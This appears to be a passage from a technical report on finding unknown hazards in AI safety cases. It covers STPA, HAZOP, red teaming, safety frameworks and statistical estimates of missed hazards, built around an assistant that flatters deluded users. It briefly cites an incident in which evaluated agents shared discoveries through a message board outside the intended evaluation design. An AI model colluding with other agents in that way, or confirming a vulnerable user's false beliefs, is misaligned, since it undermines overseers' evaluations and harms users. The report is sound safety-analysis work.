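| Not given | The manager does not approve an update that corrects a dangerous dose, so the old version stays in use | No |
| Given wrongly | The manager approves an update that gives wrong doses or leaks addresses | Not with these two losses |
| Wrong time or order | The manager approves the update before doctors have finished grading its answers | No |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after people have begun to use the assistant differently | As a hint at most |

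An approval is a single act, but the duration question makes sense if staff treat the approval as a permission that lasts until someone withdraws it. They might then notice that conversations have grown much longer since the tests, which is a step towards class C.

The most important row is "given wrongly". Analysts fill it in as "the manager approves an update that does X", taking X from their list of hazards, which they derived from the losses. If injury and loss of privacy are the only losses, X is a wrong dose or a leaked address. If the stakeholders add "serious psychological harm to a user", the analysts have to name a state of the system that would cause such harm in the worst case. The worst case is presumably a user who is already losing touch with reality, and an obvious candidate for the state is an assistant that agrees with that user. Class C therefore comes up in step 1, before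 anyone has drawn the diagram. The worst-case rule helps because it stops the team from thinking only of the average user.

Step 4 gives an alert analyst another chance to find class C. When the analysts ask why a manager would approve a harmful update, one possible answer is misleading feedback. Trial users may have given high ratings because people like agreement, or relatives may have sent letters of complaint that the support desk never passed on. But a loss scenario explains an unsafe control action that the team has already tied to a listed hazard, so the analysis can't include the discovery until someone goes back to step 1 and adds a loss. Step 4 is also hard to do well. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

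Analysts can easily reach class C by any method when they already know it is there. The worked examples show that a method can lead to it, but only experiments in which several teams analyse the same system can show how often people get there.

STPA is better than FMEA at finding harm that occurs without a component failing, but it leaves its most consequential choices to the people who run it. The *STPA Handbook* allows management, regulators or customers to define the losses. It calls the system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises drawing its boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Feakins and colleagues point out that it is still unclear who should decide which hazards count for frontier AI. The handbook also recommends recording any losses the team has excluded, which takes almost no effort and lets a reviewer object to an exclusion such as psychological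 harm.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in a service that was already running, and reported that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the start. That is a good result for the amount of work, though the people making the estimate already knew which incidents had happened.

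### Open-ended red teaming

In open-ended red teaming, testers get access to the system and a broad instruction, such as to find anything that should worry the company, rather than a list of failures to provoke. They get new ideas from what the system does, so they can find behaviour that the model learned in training and that nobody could have predicted from the design documents.

The set-up still limits what testers can see. A tester with 40 hours has time for about 480 five-minute conversations or 20 two-hour ones. If the assistant starts to confirm false beliefs only after an hour, none of the 480 short conversations will show it. But long conversations are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If something happens in one conversation in 2,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 480 conversations is 1 − (1999/2000)^480, or about 21%. In 20 conversations, it is about 1%.

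The tester also has to recognise the behaviour as a problem. Some testers of the GPT-4o update sensed a problem, but none named it. A tester who plays a deluded user knows that the belief is false and may find the assistant's agreement merely polite. The actual harm, such as a user who stops sleeping or gives up medication, would happen over weeks and outside the test. An FMEA is finished when its table is full, but red teaming has no natural end and usually stops when time or money runs out.

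### The limits of the description

In every one of these methods, the team searches inside a description that somebody wrote beforehand: the parts list in FMEA, the statement of intent in HAZOP, the losses and the control diagram in STPA. In red teaming it is the instruction to the testers and the set-up in which they work. Write D for the description and R(D) for all the hazards that a team could reach by applying its methods to D. More hours and more careful work bring the log closer to R(D), but they do not add anything from outside it. The completeness claim therefore needs support for two separate statements:

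the log contains every hazard in R(D) that matters;

every hazard that matters is in R(D).

A well-kept record of a HAZOP or an STPA supports the claim that the team worked thoroughly through its description of the system. The developer needs separate reasons to trust the description itself.

In the Hugging Face incident, a control diagram of OpenAI's evaluation as the company intended it would have had no line from one agent to another, so there would have been no control action between agents to put through the four questions. A team could have analysed that diagram perfectly and still missed the message board. It would have done better to list everything the agents could write to, including the shared service, and ask who else could read each item.

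Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, which they regard as normal for methods that depend on judgement. A developer can make use of such differences by having two groups describe the assistant independently, one from the design documents and the other from support letters and real conversations. Any element that appears in only one description is a good place to look for a missing hazard.

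### What AI developers do

Mylius found that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mention expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but do not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. After trying STPA on a published sketch of a safety case, Mylius concluded that it can find causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss, and recommended using it to complement capability thresholds and model tests, or to check what they cover. The conclusion about causes is reasonable, but the trial is weaker evidence that STPA can find new kinds of hazard, because the list of hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed already existed.

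The frameworks are weakest on unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether they had a process for finding previously unidentified risks. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on that criterion, where 0% means the framework does not mention it and 10% means the framework barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company scored above 10% on feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models either.

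These grades cover only written promises, and companies may do better in practice. Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers or reports on particular models, so Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it had described in 2022. They also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, anyone relying on a company's safety case needs to know that a search for hazards took place, and in 2025 the frameworks gave almost no assurance of that.

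Ziosi and colleagues observe that many of the frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to the tools it has access to and the setting in which people use it. For the assistant, class C depends on the setting at least as much as on the model, because it requires a vulnerable user and a long conversation.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires more. It covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must follow a structured process for identifying "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. They must list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of research, incidents, near misses and what they know about similar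 models. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code also requires open-ended testing, but as part of the analysis of each risk that the developer has already identified. This testing is meant "to improve the understanding of the systemic risk" and to find unexpected behaviour. A developer could apparently meet the requirement by exploring the risks on its list, without asking testers to look for others. Unexpected hazards can still be added to the list later, because the developer must also use information from monitoring after release to identify risks. This may include users' feedback and anonymous reports.

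Class C might get onto such a list early, since the code gives public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider. The developer could remove it at the next stage, when deciding whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the European market. A flattering assistant with a modest number of users may well not meet those criteria. A reviewer could then at least see that the developer had considered the hazard and ruled it out of scope.

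METR's *safety security framework*, a template for developers' own policies, has a separate section on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming, with a further heading for integrating the findings. This better supports a completeness claim, because the testing does not depend on a list of known risks and someone has to act on the results.

### Choosing and combining methods

Methods run on the same description of a system share its omissions, so it makes more sense to choose methods that start from different descriptions and to match each one to the part of the system it suits. For the assistant, FMEA fits the filter, the logging and the switch that takes the product offline, where the main worry is a broken part. HAZOP fits functions with a definite intent, such as looking up a customer's record or directing someone to an emergency line. STPA fits the decisions around the model, including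 those about releases, monitoring and complaints. Red teaming fits the model's behaviour in conversation, which has no detailed design.

If time is short, the first step of STPA is probably the best use of it. Naming losses with people from outside the engineering team takes an afternoon, and in the worked example this step determined whether class C came up. A few very long test conversations would be the next priority. The team should then add whatever the testers find odd to the descriptions, so that a remark about tone becomes an element of the HAZOP's intent or a new loss in the STPA.

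Carlucci and colleagues show what analysts can find by describing a system differently. Besides STPA, they applied two less familiar methods to a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents. In one of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the analyst starts from documents about how an organisation should work and looks for missing roles and responsibilities. In the companies' published material, they found a named authority that could expand the use of a model before an audit, but no matching authority to cut it back. They do not infer that nobody inside the companies has that power.

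The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from everyday work, including its shortcuts and variations. The analyst asks how these could combine to cause harm even though every control works as designed. For example, staff might grant more and more exceptions to the permission rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they weaken the controls. An STPA diagram of the intended controls would not show these changes.

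They suggest running STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that the results of each can inform the next. They ran the three in parallel, so they have not tested that order. They also could not observe anyone at work, which FRAM requires, so their patterns of drift are candidates that a developer would have to check against its own records. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an AI agent that was deliberately working around the controls.

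### Language models as analysts

A procedure with fixed questions suits a language model, which can fill in 560 HAZOP combinations in minutes. Mylius counts this as one of the advantages of STPA over less structured methods. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several tests of how well it works. In one, 64% of a model's answers contained something useful. In another, between 19% and 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models made sense, and in a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. The tests date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are probably too low for today. The percentages also cover only what the models wrote, so they can't support a claim of completeness, which depends on what the models left out.

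Siddique is more concerned about the people who read the output. An engineer who starts from a model's list tends to think in its categories, to spend most of the time checking its entries, and to doubt a hazard that the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the work. Siddique puts invented but plausible numbers on these effects. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model alone finds 65%. After reading the model's list, the engineer finds only about 8.6% of the hazards it missed, so together they find

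0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68,

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the model for gaps, Siddique's figures give about 90%.

The size of the effect depends on assumed numbers that nobody has measured in safety work, and the effect shrinks as models improve. By Siddique's formula, reading the model's list first stops doing harm once the model finds about 84% of the hazards by itself. The paper gives 74%, apparently because of an arithmetic error. But a developer rarely knows what share its model finds, and having the engineers search first has little downside.

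In another of Siddique's arrangements, three engineers and the model work separately and then pool their results. They find 88% of the hazards. Nearly all of the missing 12% is due to an assumed blind spot that they all share, so adding more analysts would change almost nothing. An obvious source of such a blind spot is a description given to all of them, including the model.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose loss scenarios and sort them into groups. They warn that this help can skew which scenarios get considered, and they present their results as candidates rather than a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the kind of AI tool that performs safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the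 analysis. Given such a description, the tool could produce a thorough analysis of the wrong system. An out-of-date description would have the same effect.

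## Measuring what a search has missed

When two teams analyse the same system separately, each usually finds many hazards that the other misses. Researchers have measured this in hospitals, a defence project and the building industry. A developer can use the overlap between the teams' lists to estimate how many hazards neither team found, although the estimate is usually too low.

### Two teams, one system

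In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) followed up two teams they had recruited in 2009 from large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. In the first results, which Westgard (2012) summarises in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team had missed about two-thirds of the other's list. The teams also disagreed completely about which five failures mattered most.

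Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which accounted for seven of the other nine incidents and were the failure staff reported most often. The teams had relied on their own experience, and would probably have found this failure by searching the database for an hour.

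*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used SWIFT for two hours and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch, and found 72. If partial matches count as half, each group found only about a third of the other's risks. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and recording the wrong dose had no match at all.

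Nine of the ten participants believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Earlier investigations at the same service had found a key problem in communication with other services, especially family doctors, but both lists largely omitted it. Both groups had worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group discussed another known problem, whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure and never added it to the final list.

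Potts and colleagues changed both the people and the method, so they could not tell which caused the difference. The hospital teams disagreed just as much even though they used the same method, which suggests that the choice of people matters a great deal. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, but this seems to be rare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used only one.

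Professionals with more time came closer to agreement. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) studied two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Each spent about 350 hours on the early safety work. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had 46 and 40 hazards on their logs, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, though a different auditor matched the logs the second time, and more generous matching may explain part of the improvement. Some of the remaining differences came from the contractors' different designs, but one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both of which look obvious afterwards.

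### Comparing methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. They divided 21 students into three groups and had them analyse three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system, and wrote down safety requirements for the software.

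On average, STPA users reported 44.3% of the full list of requirements, compared with 32.6% for FMEA and 23.1% for fault trees. The full list was everything the students had reported with any technique. The three shares add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two groups found the same requirement or if the total counted duplicates more than once. The percentages therefore show how the students' output divided between the techniques, but not what proportion of all the requirements that should have been found each technique uncovered. They are modest evidence that beginners produce more with STPA. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but its users still reported slightly more requirements per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements rather than hazards, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether STPA reveals new kinds of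 harm.

### Building sites

Construction researchers have compared the hazards identified in plans and by workers with fuller lists. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) examined method statements, which describe how a contractor will do a job safely, from three British projects. The highest share of hazards identified was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7% of the statements included every hazard they should have. The paper's full list contained the hazards that the writers should have identified from what was then known, so a hazard new to the whole industry would not count as missed.

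Results from construction sites look worse. *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020) cites research suggesting that people fail to recognise over 40% of hazards on typical American sites, and up to 57% in Britain and Australia. ENR's *CII research shows potential for safety productivity gains* describes a team that observed 18 crews on two projects and concluded that workers identify fewer than half of the hazards on average. The team defined a hazard as possible contact with a source of energy, such as gravity or electricity, so its full list of hazards excluded any other kind of harm.

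Albert and colleagues also describe how people miss hazards. Many stop searching after naming a few familiar ones, such as trips and falls. Others watch the main task and ignore the area around it. In an eye-tracking demonstration, one person looked straight at welding but did not report the fumes as a hazard. Workers are also more likely to overlook hazards that cause no immediate injury. The invented assistant's class C, confirming users' false beliefs, likewise causes no immediate injury.

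None of these researchers had the true list of hazards, so each used a substitute:

| Study | Result | Substitute for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | The teams' lists covered 13 of 22 incidents | Incidents that staff reported over three years |
| Potts and colleagues | Each group found about a third of the other's risks | The other group's list, with earlier safety work as a further check |
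| Caseley and colleagues | The final logs held 40 and 41 of 46 hazards | Both contractors' logs combined |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 44%, 33% and 23% of requirements | Everything that the students reported |
| Carter and Smith | At best 90%, 73% and 67% of hazards | Hazards that the writers should have known about |

None of these substitutes includes hazards that nobody reported, listed or knew about, so most of the results probably overstate the share of hazards that the searches found. The student experiment may be an exception because of the possible double counting. None of the studies took place at an AI developer. Even so, a developer that has run one short search with one team should probably expect at least half of the hazards on a second team's list to be new.

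### Estimating the remainder from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If half of the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces this method, called capture-recapture, to a Danish study of fish in 1896 and applies it to any search by two people for a finite number of items.

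Suppose the 32 entries in the assistant's hazard log came from two teams. Team one listed 24 hazards and team two listed 20, with 12 in common. Team two therefore found half of team one's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 20 are half of 40. In general, with n₁ and n₂ hazards on the two lists and m in common,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

The teams found 32 different hazards, so about eight are missing. When the overlap is small, a chance match or two can change this estimate a great deal, and with no overlap it becomes infinite. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

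N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 25 × 21 / 13 − 1 ≈ 39.4.

Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's figure is often too low as an average. When both teams try to find everything, they recommend estimating the number of missing hazards as

(n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m = 13 × 9 / 12 ≈ 9.8.

Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 6.2, so 4 to 16 missing hazards would be unsurprising even if all the assumptions held. A developer that reports "eight missing" without this range makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

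Potts and colleagues used Chapman's formula to estimate a total of 190 risks, of which their two groups had found about 110. The same formula gives about 144 failures for the hospital teams, which had found 83. Caseley and colleagues used the simple formula and estimated 83.6 hazards at the halfway point, when the contractors had found 64, and 46.9 at the end, when they had found 46.

All these figures depend on somebody's judgement about which entries match. One defence contractor had written "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. The two people who matched the lists for Potts and colleagues agreed only moderately at first. The estimate of missing hazards falls from eight to three if a generous reader finds 15 matches in the assistant's two lists, and rises to 14 if a strict reader accepts only ten. Somebody outside both teams should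 do the matching and write down the rules before seeing the lists.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The simple formula is right only if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely for hazards. Suppose the assistant has 30 hazards that are easy to spot and 40 that are hard. Team one finds 20 of the easy ones and team two finds 18, so by chance they share about 20 × 18 / 30 = 12. Team one finds four of the hard ones and team two finds two, and they probably share none. The lists again contain 24 and 20 hazards with 12 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 40. Together the teams have found 32 hazards, so the formula implies that eight are missing, when 38 are.

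The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let N be the true number of hazards, and p₁ and p₂ the shares of them that the two teams find. Let c be the covariance, which is positive when the hazards that one team finds tend to be the ones that the other finds too. The estimate is then roughly

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c).

If c is zero, the estimate is about right. In the example with 70 hazards, p₁p₂ is about 0.098 and c is about 0.076, so the estimate is 56% of the true number. c will usually be positive for two teams of engineers with the same training, checklist and description of the system, even if they never speak to each other.

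The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on medical advice and the other on customer data, they will find few of the same hazards because they divided up the work. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances of being found can bias the result in arbitrary ways. Teams with different backgrounds are still better for finding hazards, even if they make the estimate harder to interpret.

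Hazards outside the description that both teams share, as class C may be, are a more serious problem because the teams' lists would look the same whether there were one such hazard or 50. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that nobody can reliably estimate the total when many items have almost no chance of being found. They propose estimating only the number of items whose chance of discovery is above some threshold. For the assistant, that would be the number of hazards that teams like these could reasonably find from this description. Webster and Kemp likewise warn that two searchers who both miss a hard-to-find group will overrate their thoroughness, but think that even a lower bound is better than no estimate.

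*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested such estimates against known numbers of defects. Software professionals at NASA, working separately, had searched eight requirements documents. One of these, a 17-page document for a cash machine, had 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no formula was accurate enough to use. With four or five inspectors, the best formulas allowed for some defects being harder to find than others and had a typical error of between 5% and 16%.

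Few developers will pay for four complete hazard analyses. A cheaper way to get several lists of hazards is to have the eight members of a workshop each write their own for an hour before anyone speaks. If everyone had read the same description, the lists would share a weakness, but the developer would at least have more than two to compare.

Another approach, which Briand and colleagues trace to Harlan Mills in 1972, is to plant defects in software and count how many the testers find. A developer could withhold from its team ten hazards known from other companies' incidents and see how many the team names. Critics objected that planted software defects are easier to find than natural ones. Hazards that have already caused incidents elsewhere are probably also easier to find, so a team that finds seven of the ten has probably found less than 70% of all the hazards. If it finds only three,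 the developer has a clear reason to search again.

### Counting the problems that appear only once

Once people use a system, their reports provide another estimate. Suppose the assistant's support desk has received 200 reports and sorted them into kinds of problem, and six of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next report shows a new kind of problem at

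6 / 200 = 3%.

To see why, we can remove one report at random and check whether the other 199 include one of the same kind. They won't if the removed report was the only one of its kind, which is true of six of the 200 reports. The next report to arrive is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about six in 200. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) calls this chance the "missing mass".

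Six is a small count, and chance could easily have made it three or ten, which would give 1.5% or 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however the kinds are distributed. With N reports, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N),

except with probability γ. For 200 reports and γ = 5%, the limit comes to 36 percentage points, which is useless beside an estimate of 3%. Getting it down to one point would take about 257,000 reports. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case, but a developer who wants a guarantee needs far more than a few hundred reports.

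The 3% describes how often new kinds of problem will appear, not how bad they will be. A new kind might be as minor as a spelling habit or as serious as a user who stops taking medication. If the average new problem did 50 times as much harm as the average known one, new kinds would account for 3% of the reports but about 61% of the harm.

Reports are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. People who are losing touch with reality rarely complain that the assistant agrees with them, so class C will be rarer among reports than among conversations. Even when a relative writes in, a clerk may file the letter under "inaccurate information", and the count of new kinds will not change. To reduce both problems, a developer could sample conversations at random and have reviewers describe anything troubling in their own words, without seeing the hazard log. Someone else could then group the descriptions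 into kinds.

The estimate also requires the reports to be independent and to come from a situation that stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the old reports describe a system that is no longer in use. OpenAI's GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour within days, and a low missing mass for the previous version would not have applied to the updated one. A change in the users can also make old reports out of date. Reports of attacks are rarely independent, because attackers learn from one another and look for weaknesses that the developer has missed.

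*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom connected this kind of estimate to the risk of deploying machine-learning systems. It proposes measuring how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples, including those with none. The assistant's staff could sort conversations by subject and length and calculate what share falls in groups with, say, fewer than five test conversations. If 4% of real conversations last over an hour and the testers never tried one that long, the staff would see a gap where class C occurs, even if they had never thought of class C. This works only if somebody thinks to sort by length.

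### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

ISO 21448, a standard for makers of automated cars, deals directly with unknown hazards. It covers danger that arises when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works but the software does not recognise an overturned lorry. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. The maker tries to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous.

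*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a process in which the maker first tests the known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the maker changes the system and tests again. The search continues after release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the maker should use this monitoring to check the risk estimate it made at release. An AI developer could easily do the same by forecasting how many new hazards it will find in the first three months after release and comparing the forecast with the actual number.

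The standard requires makers to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). But it gives no figure for "low enough", and it suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk without choosing one. Suppose a maker accepts at most one dangerous event per million kilometres. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Nimrod fleet, it must drive about three million kilometres without such an event to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. A collision counts whether or not anyone had foreseen its cause, so these test drives cover known and unknown scenarios together. The maker can therefore put an upper bound on the risk from unknown hazards without naming or counting them, which comparing two lists cannot do.

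A low average risk can hide a high risk to a few people. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes a second condition in the standard, that no known scenario may create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The assistant needs the same condition because class C endangers a small number of vulnerable users and hardly affects the average conversation.

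### What would have to hold for an AI model

Counting bad outcomes works for cars partly because people recognise a collision when it happens. To count them for the assistant, somebody would have to recognise serious harm of any kind and trace it to a conversation. This might be possible for leaked addresses, but often not for Class C, because the harm may look like an illness unrelated to the software.

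The trial would also have to resemble real use. Volunteers who sign up for an early version are unlikely to include many people in a mental health crisis, and testers rarely talk to a product for three hours a night. The model, its tools and its users would also have to stay much the same from the trial to the end of the period the safety case covers. That might be realistic for a fixed version over a few weeks, but less so for a product whose developer changes it every month, or whose users gradually start asking it for deeply personal advice, as happened with ChatGPT.

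Events in the trial would also have to be reasonably independent. One driver's mistake does not usually lead other drivers to repeat it, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents shared what they had discovered. A thousand uneventful runs by separate agents would therefore have been poor evidence of how a thousand agents would behave when they could communicate.

Even if all this held, the developer might not have enough experience to draw on. The assistant's acceptance limit is a 5% chance of serious harm per quarter across the whole service. The developer would need about 58 quarters' worth of use without serious harm, or more than 14 years, to show with 95% confidence from that record alone that the assistant meets the limit. For a catastrophe, the limit would presumably be far stricter and the time required far longer. Statistical testing therefore suits harms that are frequent, quick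 to appear and easy to recognise. For rare disasters, the developer has to rely mainly on arguments about the design and on the quality of the search.

### What a developer can write in the safety case

The table gives wording that the evidence would support for the assistant, and wording that goes too far.

| Evidence | A developer may write | A developer may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of 24 and 20 hazards, with 12 in common | "Simple estimates suggest that eight to ten hazards of the kind these teams can find are missing. The true number may be much higher." | "The log contains 80% of all hazards." |
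| A second team that finds almost nothing new | "A second team, working from the same description, added one hazard." | "The log is complete." |
| Six kinds of problem that appear once in 200 reports | "If this version and its use stay the same, about 3% of new reports will show a new kind of problem." | "The risk from unknown hazards is 3%." |
| A random sample of 30,000 conversations without recognised serious harm | "With 95% confidence, harm that our reviewers would recognise occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 such conversations." | "No unknown hazard can cause serious harm." |

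Developers should list the assumptions beside each estimate, as defeaters that a reviewer can investigate. For an estimate based on two lists, they should state who was on each team, what description the teams worked from, whether the teams had any contact, and who matched the entries. Readers can then judge how far below the truth the estimate is likely to be.

Poor overlap between two teams' hazard logs is stronger evidence that the combined log is incomplete than good overlap is that it is complete. Suppose the teams have a 90% chance of largely agreeing if the combined log is complete, and a 50% chance if it is incomplete, because they may share the same blind spot. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, broad agreement scores 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, in favour of completeness, and broad disagreement scores −0.4/0.6, or about −0.67. With these invented figures, a developer whose teams disagree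 should search again before release, while one whose teams agree has only modest support for the claim that the log is complete.

Nobody knows how likely or severe the estimated eight missing hazards are, so the developer also can't add them to the 3% risk total, for instance by assuming that each is as dangerous as the average hazard on the log. The developer has to judge separately how much probability to set aside for hazards that nobody has named, and should say that this is a judgement. A developer that has run only one search with one team has no overlap to measure, and should write that it has no estimate of what the search missed.

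## How formal models describe not having thought of something

The risk estimate for the chat assistant includes no risk from class C, in which the assistant confirms users' false beliefs. The total risk is 3% whether the staff considered class C and gave it a probability of zero or never thought of it. A reviewer can challenge the staff's judgement that the probability is zero, but only if they made that judgement.

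Economists, logicians and computer scientists have tried since the 1980s to describe exactly what it means not to have thought of something, which they call unawareness. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, compares it with two more familiar kinds of ignorance. Under risk, a person can list everything relevant that might happen and give each item a probability. Under ambiguity, the person has the full list but struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete.

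### Zero probability and unawareness

Decision theorists call an event "null" for a person if changing what the person would receive in that event never changes their choices. If the staff give class C a probability of zero, harm from class C is null, but the absence of such harm is not, because they are certain of it and care what they would receive in that case. If the staff are unaware of class C, both the harm and its absence are null. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) shows that this pattern of choices identifies unawareness.

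In principle, somebody could tell the two conditions apart by offering the staff a contract that pays a bonus for every quarter in which the assistant confirms no delusions. Staff who had dismissed class C would value the bonus highly, and unaware staff would ignore it. In practice, reading the contract would probably make the unaware staff think of class C, which would spoil the test.

Most of the models also include a symmetry condition, under which a person is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its negation. So staff who claim in a safety case that the assistant never confirms delusions have thought of class C, even if the claim is false.

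*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) separates three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. The assistant's staff know what flattery and delusions are, so they could conceive of class C as soon as somebody mentioned it, but they are not attending to it. A well-chosen prompt may be enough to close this kind of gap, but not one where people lack the concept.

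### The standard model of knowledge

The standard model starts with a set of states, Ω, where each state is a complete description of how things might be. To keep the example small, we assume that the assistant causes at most one serious harm in the quarter. There are four states: harm from class A (wrong medical advice), harm from class B (leaked customer data), harm from class C, and no harm. An event is any set of states, so "the assistant causes serious harm" is the set of the first three.

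In each state ω, a person considers some set of states possible, written P(ω). The person knows an event E if every state they consider possible belongs to E:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

K(E) is also a set of states, so it is an event that a person can know or fail to know. With ¬ for "not", K(¬K(E)) means that the person knows that they don't know E. In ordinary uncertainty, for example, the staff don't know whether the assistant will give a wrong dose this quarter, and they know that they don't.

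*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates unawareness with a man who has a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and he does not know that he does not know, because he has never thought about the regulations.

### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues add an operator U, where U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E. They don't define it, but ask it to meet three conditions:

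1. Plausibility: if you are unaware of something, you do not know it, and you do not know that you do not know it.
2. KU introspection: you can never know that you are unaware of a particular thing.
3. AU introspection: if you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Together, the three conditions rule out any unawareness, though each seems harmless on its own. For example, somebody who could say "I am unaware of class C" would have class C in mind, and so would not be unaware of it.

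Suppose that in some state the staff are unaware of class C. By AU introspection, they are unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility applies to that fact too, so they do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of class C. KU introspection simplifies this awkward sentence. Nobody can ever know that they are unaware of class C, so "the staff do not know that they are unaware of class C" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω. The staff therefore fail to know Ω. In symbols,

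U(C) ⊆ U(U(C)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(C))) = ¬K(Ω).

In the standard model, every state a person considers possible belongs to Ω, so everyone knows Ω in every state. This property, called necessitation, makes ¬K(Ω) empty. U(C) is therefore empty too, which means there is no state in which the staff are unaware of class C.

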